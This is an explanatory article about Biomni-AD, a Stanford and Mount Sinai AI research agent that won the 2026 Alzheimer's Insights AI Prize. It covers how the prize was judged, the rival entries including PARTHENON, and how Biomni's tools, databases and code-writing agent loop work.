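# Biomni-AD, the AI research agent that won a $1 million Alzheimer's prize

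## What is Biomni-AD, and what did it win?

Biomni-AD is an AI agent for Alzheimer's research, built jointly by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, and Stanford University, in California. A scientist types a question in plain English, and the agent drafts an analysis plan, selects data, writes and runs the code, and returns charts and a report. On 20 March 2026, the Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative (AD Data Initiative) named Biomni-AD one of two winners of its Alzheimer's Insights AI Prize, with $1 million for each winning team. It announced the winners in Copenhagen at AD/PD, a conference on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases.

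The AD Data Initiative is a nonprofit coalition of advocacy groups, government bodies, companies and philanthropies that tries to get existing dementia data to more people who could use them. It had planned for a single winner but doubled the prize money so that the company Prima Mente could win too. In its announcement, *Alzheimer’s Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), the coalition said that Biomni-AD does slow research tasks in minutes and more accurately than general AI models, but it gave no measurements for either claim. Most of the published test results are for Biomni, the general-purpose agent that the team adapted, so they don't measure Biomni-AD's own performance.

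### Who built it

Biomni-AD was preceded by Biomni, Stanford's open-source agent for general biomedical research. The 2025 preprint *Biomni* covers tasks as varied as diagnosing rare diseases, finding new uses for old drugs and planning how to copy a piece of DNA. Kexin Huang led its development as a doctoral student in computer science, supervised by the Stanford professor Jure Leskovec. The journal *Science* published the work in July 2026. In *Meet Biomni*, Ling (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post that biologists can use Biomni through a web page without writing code.

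Counts of Biomni's users vary. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 labs are using a prototype. In Ling's report, Leskovec spoke of more than 10,000 scientists, a smaller claim, since a lab usually has several scientists. *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026), from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports more than 15,000 scientists in the first nine months. None of these figures is about Biomni-AD.

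Kexin Huang said on Dementia Researcher's podcast *Agentic AI and the Future of Dementia Research* that once Biomni's code was public, people outside Stanford wanted to adapt it to particular diseases. The Alzheimer's version began when one of them, Kuan-lin Huang, got in touch and proposed a partnership. He is an associate professor of genetics at Mount Sinai in New York, and his research topics include Alzheimer's disease, cancer genetics and the large-scale study of proteins, according to Mount Sinai's *Kuan-Lin Huang, PhD*. The coalition's page for the finalists, *Team Biomni-AD*, reflects both origins by linking to Stanford's repository of Biomni code and to Kuan-lin Huang's own copy.

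Mount Sinai and Stanford's student newspaper, each writing for a home audience, emphasized their own institution's researchers. Mount Sinai (2026) announced that a team under Kuan-lin Huang had won, and mentioned "partners at Stanford University" without naming them. The student newspaper's article, *Stanford’s Biomni-AD team wins $1 million prize for Alzheimer’s research tool* (2026), calls Biomni-AD a joint project in its first sentence, but it quotes Leskovec and Kexin Huang and never names Kuan-lin Huang. Both emphases are defensible, because Stanford's researchers made the underlying agent, and Kuan-lin Huang proposed the Alzheimer's version and brought the knowledge of the disease. The prize announcement lists the two institutions side by side and names no leader.

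In September 2025, half a year before the award, the Stanford team spun Biomni out into a venture-funded startup called Phylo, though the original code remains open source. According to Stanford HAI, Kexin Huang runs the company and Leskovec is its scientific co-founder, so both men have a commercial interest in Biomni's reputation.

### Plenty of data, in too many places

Several diseases cause dementia, a lasting decline in memory and thinking. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports in *Dementia* (2026) that 57 million people had dementia in 2021, with nearly 10 million new cases a year. Alzheimer's is the most common cause and may contribute to 60–70% of cases.

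The prize announcement also includes a forecast that 152 million people will have Alzheimer's by 2050. The Stanford Daily repeated the figure, and Mount Sinai rounded it to "more than 150 million". This is wrong, because the figure covers every form of dementia. It matches the forecast that Nichols, Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) made in *Estimation of the global prevalence of dementia in 2019*, a study with funding from the Gates Foundation and from Gates Ventures, the private office of Bill Gates, who also backs the prize. They estimated that 57.4 million people had dementia in 2019 and projected 152.8 million in 2050, with an uncertainty range of 130.8 to 175.9 million. If Alzheimer's keeps its present share of dementia cases, roughly 92 to 107 million people would have it in 2050. Nearly all of the projected increase comes from population growth and ageing. Nichols and colleagues expect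 the age-adjusted proportion of people with dementia to stay about the same.

Scientists study Alzheimer's with many methods, each of which produces a different kind of data. "Omics" is the general term for measuring very many molecules of one kind at once, such as genes in genomics or proteins in proteomics. A proteomics study might measure thousands of proteins in a blood sample from each volunteer to find those whose levels differ in people with Alzheimer's. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of thousands of people with a disease to that of thousands without it, at up to millions of positions, to find variants that are more common in the patients. For the usual late-onset form of Alzheimer's, the strongest such association is at a gene called APOE. Kexin Huang told The Stanford Daily that he carries a high-risk version of it.

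A signal in the DNA doesn't show which cells matter. Single-cell RNA sequencing can help by measuring which genes are active in each of thousands of individual cells. In a sample of brain tissue, it might show that a suspect gene is very active in microglia, the brain's immune cells, and nearly inactive in neurons. To find out what the gene does there, a lab can run a CRISPR screen. The lab uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off many genes, typically one per cell, and then checks which losses have an effect, such as stopping microglia from clearing away debris. Researchers also use brain scans, clinical records and biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or its progress in a patient, such as a raised level of a certain form of the protein tau in the blood.

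A good idea for a drug should hold up across several of these kinds of evidence, but an expert in one is seldom an expert in the others. Teams of specialists can combine the evidence, slowly, but "no human researcher can synthesize all of it at once," Leskovec told The Stanford Daily. The case for an agent depends on how much of the teams' work it can take over.

The data are also stored in different places. *AD Workbench* (McHugh, Clement and Phatak, 2025) describes the coalition's attempt to connect them through a free online platform of the same name, where researchers can find, request and analyse Alzheimer's datasets. The platform links repositories that developed separately, including the Dementias Platform UK, Vivli (which holds data from clinical trials) and a European catalogue that covers more than 250,000 participants from 95 studies. In April 2025 researchers could use it to request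 more than 5.8 million participant records from 105 studies. A year later the number of datasets had reached 325, according to *From Innovation to Impact* (2026) by Niranjan Bose, the coalition's interim executive director. Even a single dataset can contain many kinds of data. The BIOCARD study from Johns Hopkins University, one of the new additions, has followed more than 470 people since 1995 with clinical assessments, blood and spinal-fluid tests and two kinds of brain scan.

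Bose named three obstacles on the Dementia Researcher podcast. Separate systems make it hard to analyse datasets together. Some old studies exist only on paper or lack a key to their variables. Newcomers must also satisfy each study's consent forms and sharing agreements, which can take weeks or months. Pappas, Xiao and colleagues (2025) likewise blame heavy-handed rules and restrictions for the difficulty of sharing complex biomarker data in *A unified framework for federated discovery, interrogation, and analysis*. McHugh and colleagues counted 842 access requests, of which data owners had approved 623.

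An AI agent can help with some of these problems much more than others. Agents are good at programming chores such as matching up the column names of two studies. They are less help with getting permission to use data, because that decision belongs to the people who hold it. Bose hopes that agents will one day check applications against consent forms, so that a person can approve them in a day or two.

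### From chatbot to agent

Any such agent is built around a large language model, an AI model that is trained on text and can write prose and code. Given the words "The APOE gene raises the risk of", the model will probably continue with "Alzheimer's disease". An agent is a language model connected to tools. Leskovec's comparison, in Stanford University's account, is that "a carpenter without tools is just a carpenter who can talk". The agent plans a task, takes a step, checks the result and continues until the task is done. A simple agent might search a database for papers on APOE, find nothing useful, and try again with different terms.

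Bose offered a good test question on the podcast: why do more women than men get Alzheimer's? For dementia as a whole, Nichols and colleagues estimated that there were 1.69 women with the condition for every man in 2019.

A plain chatbot would answer in a few paragraphs. It would probably mention that women live longer, that the high-risk version of APOE may do more harm in women, and that menopause may play a part. All of that is reasonable, and all of it is a digest of what other people have already written. (Many commercial chatbots now search the web and run code as well, so the real contrast is between a language model on its own and one with tools.)

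An agent given the same question would plan an analysis and carry it out. It might find studies that recorded each person's sex, age, APOE type and diagnosis, combine them into one table, and test whether the gap between the sexes remains after adjusting for age. Then it would write the code. If one study records sex as "F" and "M" and another as 1 and 2, the first attempt might fail, and the agent would read the error message, rewrite the code and run it again. It would finish with a chart, an estimate of how much of the gap age explains, and a few possible explanations for the rest. That estimate may be one that nobody has published. A colleague can rerun the code behind it, and somebody needs to check the work, because a chart made from wrongly merged tables can look as convincing as a correct one.

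Bose's goal is an agent that would also file the data requests, perhaps for ten datasets from four platforms, and return with five hypotheses for the laboratory. His newsletter, *From Innovation to Impact*, describes Biomni-AD itself more narrowly. It says the agent turns a question into a research plan, which the scientist can approve or change, then carries out the plan step by step, flags and fixes likely data-entry errors, and produces graphs and summaries that others can verify.

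Kexin Huang described a typical job for Biomni-AD to Dementia Researcher. A researcher has a single-cell RNA sequencing dataset, a huge table of gene activity in individual cells, and wants to know what type each cell is. Researchers usually discard the poor-quality cells, group similar ones together, see which genes stand out in each group, and search the literature for the cell type that fits. With Biomni-AD, the scientist uploads the table and states the goal. The agent may ask clarifying questions before it proposes a plan, carries out the analysis and writes a report. The scientist can then ask follow-up questions. This is routine work, and an experienced biologist has a fair chance of spotting a wrong label.

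The developers and the judges call Biomni-AD a "co-scientist", meaning an agent that takes part in several stages of research under a scientist's direction. In the example of women and men, a co-scientist would use the chart to suggest an experiment, such as comparing microglia from female and male donors with the same APOE type. Leskovec told The Stanford Daily that the aim "was never a smarter tool" and that the team wanted a capable research partner. Kexin Huang's phrase on the podcast, "virtual research intern", fits his account of the work better, because people still choose the question and decide which hypothesis to pursue. They also need to know the field well enough to review the output before anyone starts laboratory work based on it.

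## How were the winners chosen?

The AD Data Initiative's judges chose the winners based on written proposals, short presentations and software demonstrations. The initiative has not described any test in which the finalists' agents all attempted the same tasks. The award therefore reflects experts' opinions of Biomni-AD, and how much it means depends on who the judges were and what they were looking for.

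### Who was behind the prize

Bill Gates, whose father died of Alzheimer's disease (HLTH, *Gates Ventures and Partners Launch $1M Prize for AI-Driven Alzheimer's Research*, 2025), made his first philanthropic investment in the disease about eight years ago, through Gates Ventures. Bose, who advises him on science, told Dementia Researcher that drugs kept failing in late-stage trials and that doctors had no easy, non-invasive way to diagnose large numbers of people. Gates asked what would happen if anyone could find and analyse the data from past studies, which led to the AD Data Initiative. This Week Health's *Gates Ventures Launches $1M AI Challenge to Revolutionize Alzheimers Research* (2025) dates the initiative's launch to 2020.

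The coalition's partners include the charity Alzheimer's Research UK and the Davos Alzheimer's Collaborative, both of which gave supportive quotes for the launch announcement, *New US$ 1 Million Prize Competition Aims to Revolutionize Alzheimer's Research* (AD Data Initiative, 2025). Neither that announcement nor the one naming the winners gives each backer's share of the prize money. Gates's own people held the main posts. Bose is a managing director at Gates Ventures and the coalition's interim head. Gregory Moore, who led the judging panel, is a senior adviser to both organisations. This is normal for a privately funded prize, but it means the chief judge was not independent of the sponsor.

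According to Bose, the idea of a prize came up at the Alzheimer's Association's international conference in 2025. The coalition could have picked some companies and commissioned agents from them. It preferred to offer $1 million and invite entries, because its own staff might have missed the best idea in what Bose called a "whiteboarding exercise". That worry seems sensible, since the coalition's director is a microbiologist who says he is neither an AI specialist nor a neuroscientist. A prize is also cheap for a sponsor. More than 180 teams did some work for this one, but the coalition promised money only to the winner, apart from help with travel for those invited to pitch.

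### What the organisers hoped AI would do

Moore and Bose had argued for more AI in Alzheimer's research before the prize opened. They co-wrote *Harnessing artificial intelligence to transform Alzheimer's disease research* (Andrieu, Bateman et al., 2025), a two-page correspondence in *Nature Medicine* that proposes four priority areas for AI in the field. The coalition promoted it in April 2025 in a notice of the same title (AD Data Initiative, 2025), saying that AI could help to clear "critical bottlenecks" in research. The prize announcement also refers readers to the four priorities, but it doesn't list them or tie the competition to any particular one.

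Gates Ventures and the coalition then commissioned a special issue of the *Journal of Prevention of Alzheimer's Disease*. In *New special journal issue showcases transformational potential of AI in Alzheimer's research*, the AD Data Initiative presents the correspondence, the journal issue and the prize as parts of one effort. The issue's papers range from speech analysis that can detect early mental decline to better ways of recruiting patients for trials. Its opening editorial, *Artificial intelligence and the acceleration of Alzheimer's research* (Moore, Bose and colleagues, 2025), is more restrained than the prize's publicity. The launch announcement promoted systems that can "operate autonomously", while the editorial calls AI an amplifier of human expertise and "not an autonomous solution". It also warns that AI tools trained on unrepresentative data may serve only a fraction of the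 world's patients.

*Towards an AI biomedical scientist* (Roberts, Landsness and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any other paper in the issue to describing a prize-winning entry. Moore and Bose co-wrote this one too, with university researchers and employees of drug companies such as Sanofi and Johnson & Johnson. The paper calls for a platform that can review the literature, suggest hypotheses, design experiments and interpret data, with a human scientist involved throughout.

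Roberts and colleagues expect this to happen in stages, starting with simpler products that an ordinary lab could use, such as accurate tools for analysing papers and datasets. They also want "negative data models", which would use experiments that found no effect (journals seldom publish these), and virtual peer review, in which software criticises a study as a referee would. Models trained directly on biomedical datasets are a longer-term aim. The group expects benefits ranging from modest improvements in particular tasks to research that goes several times faster as the systems mature.

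Of the two winners, Biomni-AD fits mostly with the tools on this list for literature and data analysis that labs could use soon. Prima Mente's platform is closer to the long-term aim because its core is a pair of models trained on measurements of cells.

C-BRAIN, the consortium behind the paper, has been building its own software instead of holding a contest. At the Alzheimer's Association's 2026 conference in London, it released three open-source tools, which WashU describes in *Global consortium launches AI tools to accelerate Alzheimer’s research, treatments*. One synthesises the literature, one searches unpublished data for insights, and one gives researchers feedback in the style of peer review.

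### From 500 registrations to two winners

The competition opened on 19 August 2025 and applications closed just over three weeks later, on 12 September. Such a short window probably favoured teams that already had a working system, as the Stanford group did with Biomni.

The coalition invited AI engineers, biologists, clinicians and technology companies to apply. The application form, *AlzInsights Prize* (AD Data Initiative), was on a recruitment website, under a note that the prize was not a job. Teams had to apply in English and submit a separate form for each idea, with a one-page CV for every key member. Letters of support and demonstration videos were optional. People who lived in a country under US financial restrictions, or worked for an organisation in one, could not enter.

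The most important rule for researchers was that an entry had to work with the coalition's own platforms, such as AD Workbench, where the winning tool would be available to the public. Even an excellent agent would not have qualified if it ran only inside one company's systems.

Nearly 500 people registered on the website, and the coalition used that number to work out how many judges it needed. Only 180 to 200 finished the application. Bose told Dementia Researcher he was surprised, because he had expected about 500 entries given how fast AI was moving.

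A panel of Alzheimer's and AI experts scored every submission. The contest then grew at each stage. The table compares the original schedule in the AD Data Initiative's *About the AlzInsights AI Prize* with what happened.

| Stage | Date | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written applications | 19 August to 12 September 2025 | no limit given | more than 180 |
| Semifinal in San Diego, around the CTAD conference on Alzheimer's trials | December 2025 | up to 8 teams | 10 teams |
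| Final in Copenhagen, at AD/PD | 17 March 2026 | up to 3 teams | 5 teams |
| Winners announced | 20 March 2026 | 1 team | 2 teams |

Bose attributes the extra winner to the quality of the entries and the need for the work. Moore called the final choice "exceptionally difficult", so the judges may also have found the teams hard to tell apart. Published scores could show whether the teams were close, but the coalition's announcement doesn't include any.

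Under the published schedule, a winning team would have spent 35 minutes in front of the judges across the two live rounds. Semifinalists had ten minutes to pitch, including a short demonstration, and then five minutes of questions. Finalists had ten minutes for each part. Semifinalists also had to submit a demo by 21 November, before they pitched, so the judges may have had more time with the software outside those sessions.

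Moore listed three criteria for the final: how rigorous the science was, how original the technology was, and how likely the project was to speed up Alzheimer's research substantially. The AD Data Initiative gave no weights for them, and its announcement names no judge except Moore. Indiana University School of Medicine's *Indiana team a finalist for Alzheimer's disease research prize* names another, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, who was on the panel that heard the university's team pitch.

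Moore said Biomni-AD stood out because experts had curated its data, which covered omics, single-cell biology, biomarkers and clinical records, and because it could plan and run reproducible analyses on its own. He praised Prima Mente for a "deeply foundational approach" that lets researchers try out ideas for treatments on simulated brain cells. The coalition invited all ten semifinalists, including the eight that won nothing, to join what it calls AI Collaboratories, where AI developers work with Alzheimer's researchers.

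### The three finalists that did not win

Aletheia, from the University of Notre Dame and Indiana University, was the most similar to Biomni-AD. It also runs inside AD Workbench and turns a goal in plain English into an automated analysis. But its purpose is narrower, as its project title indicates, *Agentic AI Platform for Alzheimer's Disease Drug Discovery* (AD Data Initiative, *Team Aletheia*). It prepares the data, picks out possible drug targets and takes the first steps towards a drug. A target is the molecule or pathway that a medicine acts on. For example, some of the newest Alzheimer's drugs clear away clumps of the protein amyloid-β, while older ones raise the level of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger.

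In the University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame-Indiana University team enters final round for Alzheimer’s Insights AI competition*, Yiyu Shi, one of the team's leaders, described two innovations in its agent. The agent pairs each target it suggests with evidence from a curated knowledge base, so that scientists can see where the idea came from. The team also wants the model to run on modest hardware and require no coding, so that researchers in poorer countries can use it. Shi hopes it will find promising targets in weeks or even days. The judges have not explained publicly why they preferred Biomni-AD.

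Fingerprint came from MIT and the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. Its full title, according to the AD Data Initiative's *Team Fingerprint*, refers to guidance on "optimal therapeutic strategy" and "multidomain intervention". A multidomain intervention normally combines several measures, such as exercise, diet and blood-pressure control. The title suggests that the project was more about choosing the right treatment or prevention plan for a person than about helping a scientist with an analysis. The Picower Institute's *Engineering precision prevention* describes the team's work as the first AI foundation model for Alzheimer's prevention. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The project has since led to a venture called General Biology, which aims to discover and develop treatments.

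The University of Pennsylvania's corteX team entered a system called AlzSage. The AD Data Initiative's *Team corteX* gives its purpose as both personalised healthcare and faster research, so its intended users may have included patients and doctors.

### PARTHENON, the other winner

PARTHENON predicts how brain cells will respond when something disturbs them. Prima Mente calls it a virtual "wet lab" (a wet lab is one where researchers work with cells and chemicals). The name is an acronym ending in "Networks of Neurological virtual cells", according to the AD Data Initiative's *Team Prima Mente*.

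Prima Mente was founded in 2022 and has offices in London, San Francisco and Dubai. The biotechnology news site GEN has reported on another of the company's models, Pleiades, which checks fragments of DNA in the blood for signs of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. Pleiades detected early-stage disease with a success rate of 89%, but PARTHENON does a different task, so that figure doesn't show how well PARTHENON works.

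Jonathan Hoover, who builds cell models at the company, explained the system to Dementia Researcher. It has two models at its core.

The cell-state model infers a cell's condition from measurements of it. It currently relies on gene activity, measured by single-cell RNA sequencing. For example, microglia in a diseased brain switch on a characteristic set of genes, and biologists call cells with this pattern disease-associated microglia. The model can be pictured as placing each cell on a map, with cells in similar conditions close together.

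The perturbation model predicts where a cell will move on that map if a researcher perturbs it, for example by adding a drug or switching off a gene with CRISPR. A user can choose a cell type and a perturbation, and ask which genes are likely to become more or less active.

Researchers looking for a treatment usually know what state the cells are in and what state they would prefer, and need to find out how to get from one to the other. Hoover's example starts with disease-associated microglia and aims for an antigen-presenting state, in which a cell displays protein fragments to other immune cells. PARTHENON returns a list of perturbations that might cause the shift, with charts for comparing them. It can also suggest combinations, in case two changes together do what neither can do alone. A lab with 100 candidate perturbations has 4,950 possible pairs to test, so a decent shortlist could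 save a lot of money.

The lab would then try a few of the suggestions on real cells. Prima Mente often works with microglia and astrocytes (another type of support cell in the brain), which it grows from stem cells. Researchers can feed their results back in to improve the models, and search AD Workbench for more training data. Hoover also sees a use besides finding drugs. Microglia grown in a dish don't behave quite like those in a brain, and PARTHENON might suggest changes that would make them more alike.

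The system currently describes the cell as a whole, so it can't directly predict what would happen to one part, such as the mitochondria that supply the cell's energy. Hoover's team hopes to add other data, including measurements of proteins and of the chemical marks on DNA that affect gene activity.

The prize announcement calls Athena an AI co-scientist, which suggests a rival to Biomni-AD, but Hoover describes it as "our system to connect co scientists" to PARTHENON's models. Prima Mente is developing its own agents, but users could also connect agents from elsewhere. Hoover's first example was Biomni, the general-purpose agent, and he did not mention a version of Athena that uses Biomni-AD.

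In such a pairing, PARTHENON might predict that switching off a certain gene would make diseased microglia look healthier. Biomni could then search the literature for other genes in the same pathway, some of which may be easier to target with a drug. PARTHENON would predict the effect of switching off each of those, and Biomni would use the predictions to draft a plan for the laboratory. The systems would complement each other because PARTHENON's cell models don't read papers and Biomni can't look up the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

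This is also the main difference between the two winning entries. Biomni-AD typically analyses existing data. If it reports that a gene is more active in patients' microglia than in other people's, another researcher can rerun the code on the same data to check the claim. PARTHENON predicts the results of experiments that haven't been done, and the only conclusive check is to do the experiment. A lab that follows a wrong prediction may spend months on the wrong gene, but a correct prediction may lead it to a target that nobody would have found in the existing data.

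Predictions of this kind warrant caution. *VCLMU* (2026), which proposes a new model for the same task, cites a systematic evaluation in which deep-learning models did no better than very simple methods. Some of those methods ignore the perturbation and give the same answer whichever gene a lab switches off. The training data are part of the difficulty. GEN reports that many single-cell datasets are noisy and that the effects of a perturbation often fail to repeat across experiments. Neither report covered PARTHENON, which may do better. Prima Mente could show that by publishing PARTHENON's accuracy next to that of the simple methods.

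### Can a prize solve anything?

Some people objected to the competition, arguing that prizes don't solve problems. Bose told Dementia Researcher that this was "a fair critique", but said the coalition wanted tools that other researchers could use to solve their own problems, and had never expected a contest to solve Alzheimer's.

In practice, the prize was a lot like a research grant with a public final. Applicants were asked for research proposals, and the application form describes the award as a "grant-funded prize." The semifinalists had to show prototypes, and the winners must make their tools available free of charge. According to the University of Notre Dame, the $1 million was meant to advance the winning team's research and improve its agent.

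The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, however. A tool for researchers is worth having if it helps them discover more, or discover it sooner, than they would have otherwise. Nobody could have known in March 2026 whether any of the finalists met that standard, so the judges had to estimate it. Their third criterion was explicitly the likelihood of speeding up research.

Both winning entries still needed important work. Moore praised PARTHENON for its "virtual neurons, microglia, and astrocytes", but Hoover said the proof of concept at the time of the competition covered only microglia and astrocytes. Prima Mente was still designing the experiments to add neurons. Kexin Huang said after the award that his team's main effort was connecting AD Workbench's datasets to Biomni, and that without those datasets the agent couldn't answer many questions that matter to Alzheimer's researchers.

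Other contests require more proof. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held a Virtual Cell Challenge, with a grand prize of $100,000, for models that do the same kind of job as PARTHENON. The *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* explains that the organisers chose 300 genes, some with dramatic effects on a cell and some with subtle ones, and a type of cell that is uncommon in the usual training data. Entrants predicted what would happen when a lab turned each gene down. The predictions were scored on three metrics, so a persuasive presentation could not make up for a weak model.

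The AD Data Initiative could have given all five finalists the same few datasets, asked for the same analyses and had outside statisticians mark the results. It would be hard to judge a research agent entirely in this way, because many, though not all, of the questions scientists put to it have no agreed answer, but the judges could have considered the marks alongside the pitches. The coalition already asks for something similar in its *Alzheimer’s Trials Data Discovery Challenge* (AD Data Initiative), in which research teams analyse a large set of clinical-trial data, and each must include a statistician and hand over all of its code.

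## How does Biomni carry out a research task?

Biomni, the general-purpose agent that Biomni-AD is built on, has two parts. Biomni-E1 is the environment, a computer system that already contains the tools, software and data biologists often need. Biomni-A1 is the agent that works in it, choosing what to use, planning an analysis, and writing and running the code. The published details are about Biomni, but Biomni-AD probably uses most of the same components, since Kexin Huang describes it as going from plan to analysis to report in much the same way.

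The Stanford team described the method in a June 2025 preprint, *Biomni*. The *Science* version, published in July 2026, is titled *Autonomous biomedical research with an artificial intelligence agent*. According to both the preprint and Stanford University's account of the *Science* paper, Biomni's environment contains 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

### Biomni-E1: the tools and data

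Biomni has 150 tools, although a good language model can write code for many standard analyses from memory. Leskovec argues that good research tools already exist, and that scientists shouldn't have to spend their time getting AI-written replacements to work. He called that "automated suffering" in *Eye on AI* (2026), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research. In his view, the environment is what separates Biomni from all-purpose agents such as Claude Code.

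To decide what to include, the team first compiled a list of what biologists do from papers on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. The team took the 100 most recent papers, all from 2024, in each of the site's 25 subjects. A language model then read every paper in chunks and listed the tasks, software and databases needed to reproduce the research. The team calls this system an action discovery agent. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, identifies the language model as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *A Research Agent for All Biology*. From a paper about tumour cells, the model might have picked out "identify the type of each cell" as a task, Scanpy as the software, and CELLxGENE, a collection of single-cell datasets, as the database.

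The preprint's abstract mentions "tens of thousands of publications", which seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Twenty-five subjects with 100 papers each makes 2,500, the same number given in the caption of the main diagram.

People then narrowed the list to the fields most relevant to drug discovery and clinical medicine, and to about 1,900 tasks that came up repeatedly. The preprint names 16 of these fields, from biochemistry to systems biology, and neuroscience isn't among them. Stanford University's summary instead describes resources for all 25 subjects, "ranging from genetics to neurology". Many of the 16 fields, including genetics and immunology, matter to Alzheimer's research, but a team adapting Biomni to a brain disease would have good reason to look for gaps.

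Reviewers next removed duplicates and anything that a few lines of code could do. Most of what remained, such as laboratory protocols and specialised AI models, needed expertise. Scientists built the tools with help from coding agents that could search the web. One tool predicts how the body would absorb and break down a candidate drug. Every tool needed a clear name, documentation and a test case that it passed. Each tool also had to output its results as a detailed log that a language model could follow.

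One successful test is a modest standard, because a tool can work on one input and fail on another. On the page for *Biomni*'s open-source code, the developers say that many of the tools are "not optimized" and ask for fixes and replacements.

The 105 software packages are mostly programs that biologists already use, such as Scanpy. The team installed them together so that the agent can switch between three programming languages (Python, R and Bash) within one analysis. This can be difficult because scientific packages often need conflicting versions of the same component, so the open-source release leaves a few out.

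Biomni-E1 handles its databases in two ways. Some are very large and have a web interface for programs, including the Protein Data Bank, which holds protein structures, and ClinVar, which records how genetic variants relate to disease. For each of these, the team wrote a single function that accepts a question in plain language. A language model inside the function reads the database's schema (the list of its fields and how they fit together) and turns the question into a formal query.

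Some mutations in the gene PSEN1 cause an inherited form of Alzheimer's that starts unusually early. If the agent needed to know which PSEN1 variants cause disease, it could send that question to the ClinVar function, which would write a query for entries where the gene is PSEN1 and the classification is "pathogenic". This saves the team from writing a separate function for every kind of search, but it also adds a step where a language model can misunderstand the question. If the query left out the classification, it would also return harmless variants, and the list would still look normal.

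The other databases have no such interface, so the developers downloaded them in advance and stored them as tables that the agent can load directly. They call this collection a data lake. In the open-source version, it takes up about 11 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop. The stored copies are quick to use, but they don't update when the original databases do. The developers froze the open-source release in April 2025.

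### The bias toward recent papers

The team took only the latest papers, so its list reflects what biologists were doing in 2024. The team acknowledges in the preprint that this "risks overlooking foundational concepts and techniques" that are still useful but rarely discussed now. For example, a statistical method from the 1990s might be the best choice for a small dataset but not appear in any of the 100 papers for its field. The sample is also thin for large fields, since every subject got 100 papers regardless of how many researchers work in it.

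The damage is probably limited. The language model learned about older methods in training, and the agent can search Google Scholar and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The agent can still write code for an old technique, but without a tested tool. Biomni's developers want future versions to cover more of the literature.

Biomni's collection of tools, software packages and databases has changed since the preprint. When the *Science* paper came out, Biomni's website listed 82 tools, 108 software packages and 68 databases, according to Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries*. That is a few more packages and databases than in the paper, but little more than half as many tools. There may be fewer tools because newer language models can write code for jobs that used to need a special tool. Two scientists who both report using Biomni may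 have had quite different resources, depending on whether they used the website or the frozen open-source release.

Users can also add their own resources. Biomni supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and the developers' example connects Biomni to information on the active ingredients of medicines. The developers are collecting contributions for a successor environment, Biomni-E2, and offer co-authorship of a paper to anyone who adds ten or more significant tools.

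### Biomni-A1: from question to report

The agent first selects from more than 300 tools, packages and databases, because describing them all in every prompt would be long and expensive, and most would be irrelevant. Biomni-A1 gives the question and the list of resources to a separate language model, which picks out the ones that look useful. For a question about cell types, it might return Scanpy and a table of genes that mark each type. It can also retrieve short guides from a "know-how library", in which scientists describe good practice for common techniques. If the selector leaves out a useful tool, the main model may never use it.

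Next, the main model writes a plan as a numbered checklist. (The preprint's methods section mentions the plan before the selection of tools, but its overview has the selection first. So does the released code, as PKU ML Agent Group (2025), a reading group at Peking University, traced it in a set of slides.)

The agent then starts on the first item. The Peking University slides show that this part of the program is a simple loop. Each reply from the language model should contain either code to run or a final answer, with labels to show which. The program runs any code and adds the output, such as a table, a number or an error message, to the conversation. The model reads the output, updates the checklist and replies again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, or when it has failed more than twice to use the right labels. Each piece of code can run for up to ten minutes, unless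 the user changes the limit.

The agent is largely a short program that passes text between a language model and a computer. Nearly all of the scientific judgement comes from the model, which users can choose. The examples on the code page use Claude 4 Sonnet, but the software also accepts models from OpenAI and Google and models that run on a lab's own machines.

In the developers' eight tests on realistic research tasks, Biomni took between 6 and 24 steps on average, depending on the kind of task. It used one to eight software packages and zero to four of the specialised tools. When it chose genes for a CRISPR screen, it mainly used databases and published papers. When it identified cell types, it rarely used the databases and mostly wrote code with packages such as Scanpy. Leskovec's case for the environment therefore seems to depend at least as much on the ordinary software as on the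 150 tools.

In a longer job from the preprint, a scientist gave Biomni a published dataset of measurements from 336,162 cell nuclei in the developing human skeleton and asked which genes control the activity of others as bone and cartilage form. Biomni worked through ten stages in just over five hours. When it ran into errors, such as variable names that didn't match, it switched to a small sample of the data and fixed the code there. It saved its code, figures and logs in an organised folder.

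But the scientist had given Biomni detailed instructions because the analysis was so long. The run is therefore better evidence that Biomni can carry out a complicated plan than that it can come up with one.

### Why it acts by writing code

Many agents act through function calls. The language model selects a function from a fixed list, fills in the inputs, receives the result and then selects another function. This works well for a single task such as looking up one gene.

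Making one tool call at a time becomes awkward when a task has many parts. A researcher might have 200 suspect genes and want to know which are active in microglia and which of those an existing drug can target. If 30 are active, an agent that looks up one gene at a time needs 200 calls for the first question and 30 for the second, and the model has to read each result and keep track of where it is. An agent that writes code can do the same work with one short program that loops through the genes and skips the drug search for any that aren't active. The program can also run several searches in parallel.

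Writing code also helps the agent handle untidy data. A fixed function accepts only the kinds of input its author expected. Suppose a laboratory's spreadsheet gives most protein levels as numbers but a few as "<10", meaning too low to measure. A function written to handle only numbers may fail on those entries. An agent that writes code can look at the column, decide how to treat the low values, and continue. It can then combine the spreadsheet with a table from the data lake and the output of a specialised tool, even though they weren't designed to work together.

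This approach comes from an earlier framework called CodeAct. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026), from a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes an agent for several sciences that also acts through code, partly because people can inspect the result. Stanford's researchers tested the approach by making a version of Biomni that chained actions one after another, without the code-based planning. The full version scored 20.4% higher on average across the eight tasks.

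The same freedom makes the agent riskier to run, because a program can delete files or send data over the internet, while a function call can do only what the function allows. The developers warn that open-source Biomni runs the model's code with full system privileges, and advise running it in an isolated environment for serious use. They also say that the public website is not for protected health information.

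### A worked example: are cancer pathways enriched?

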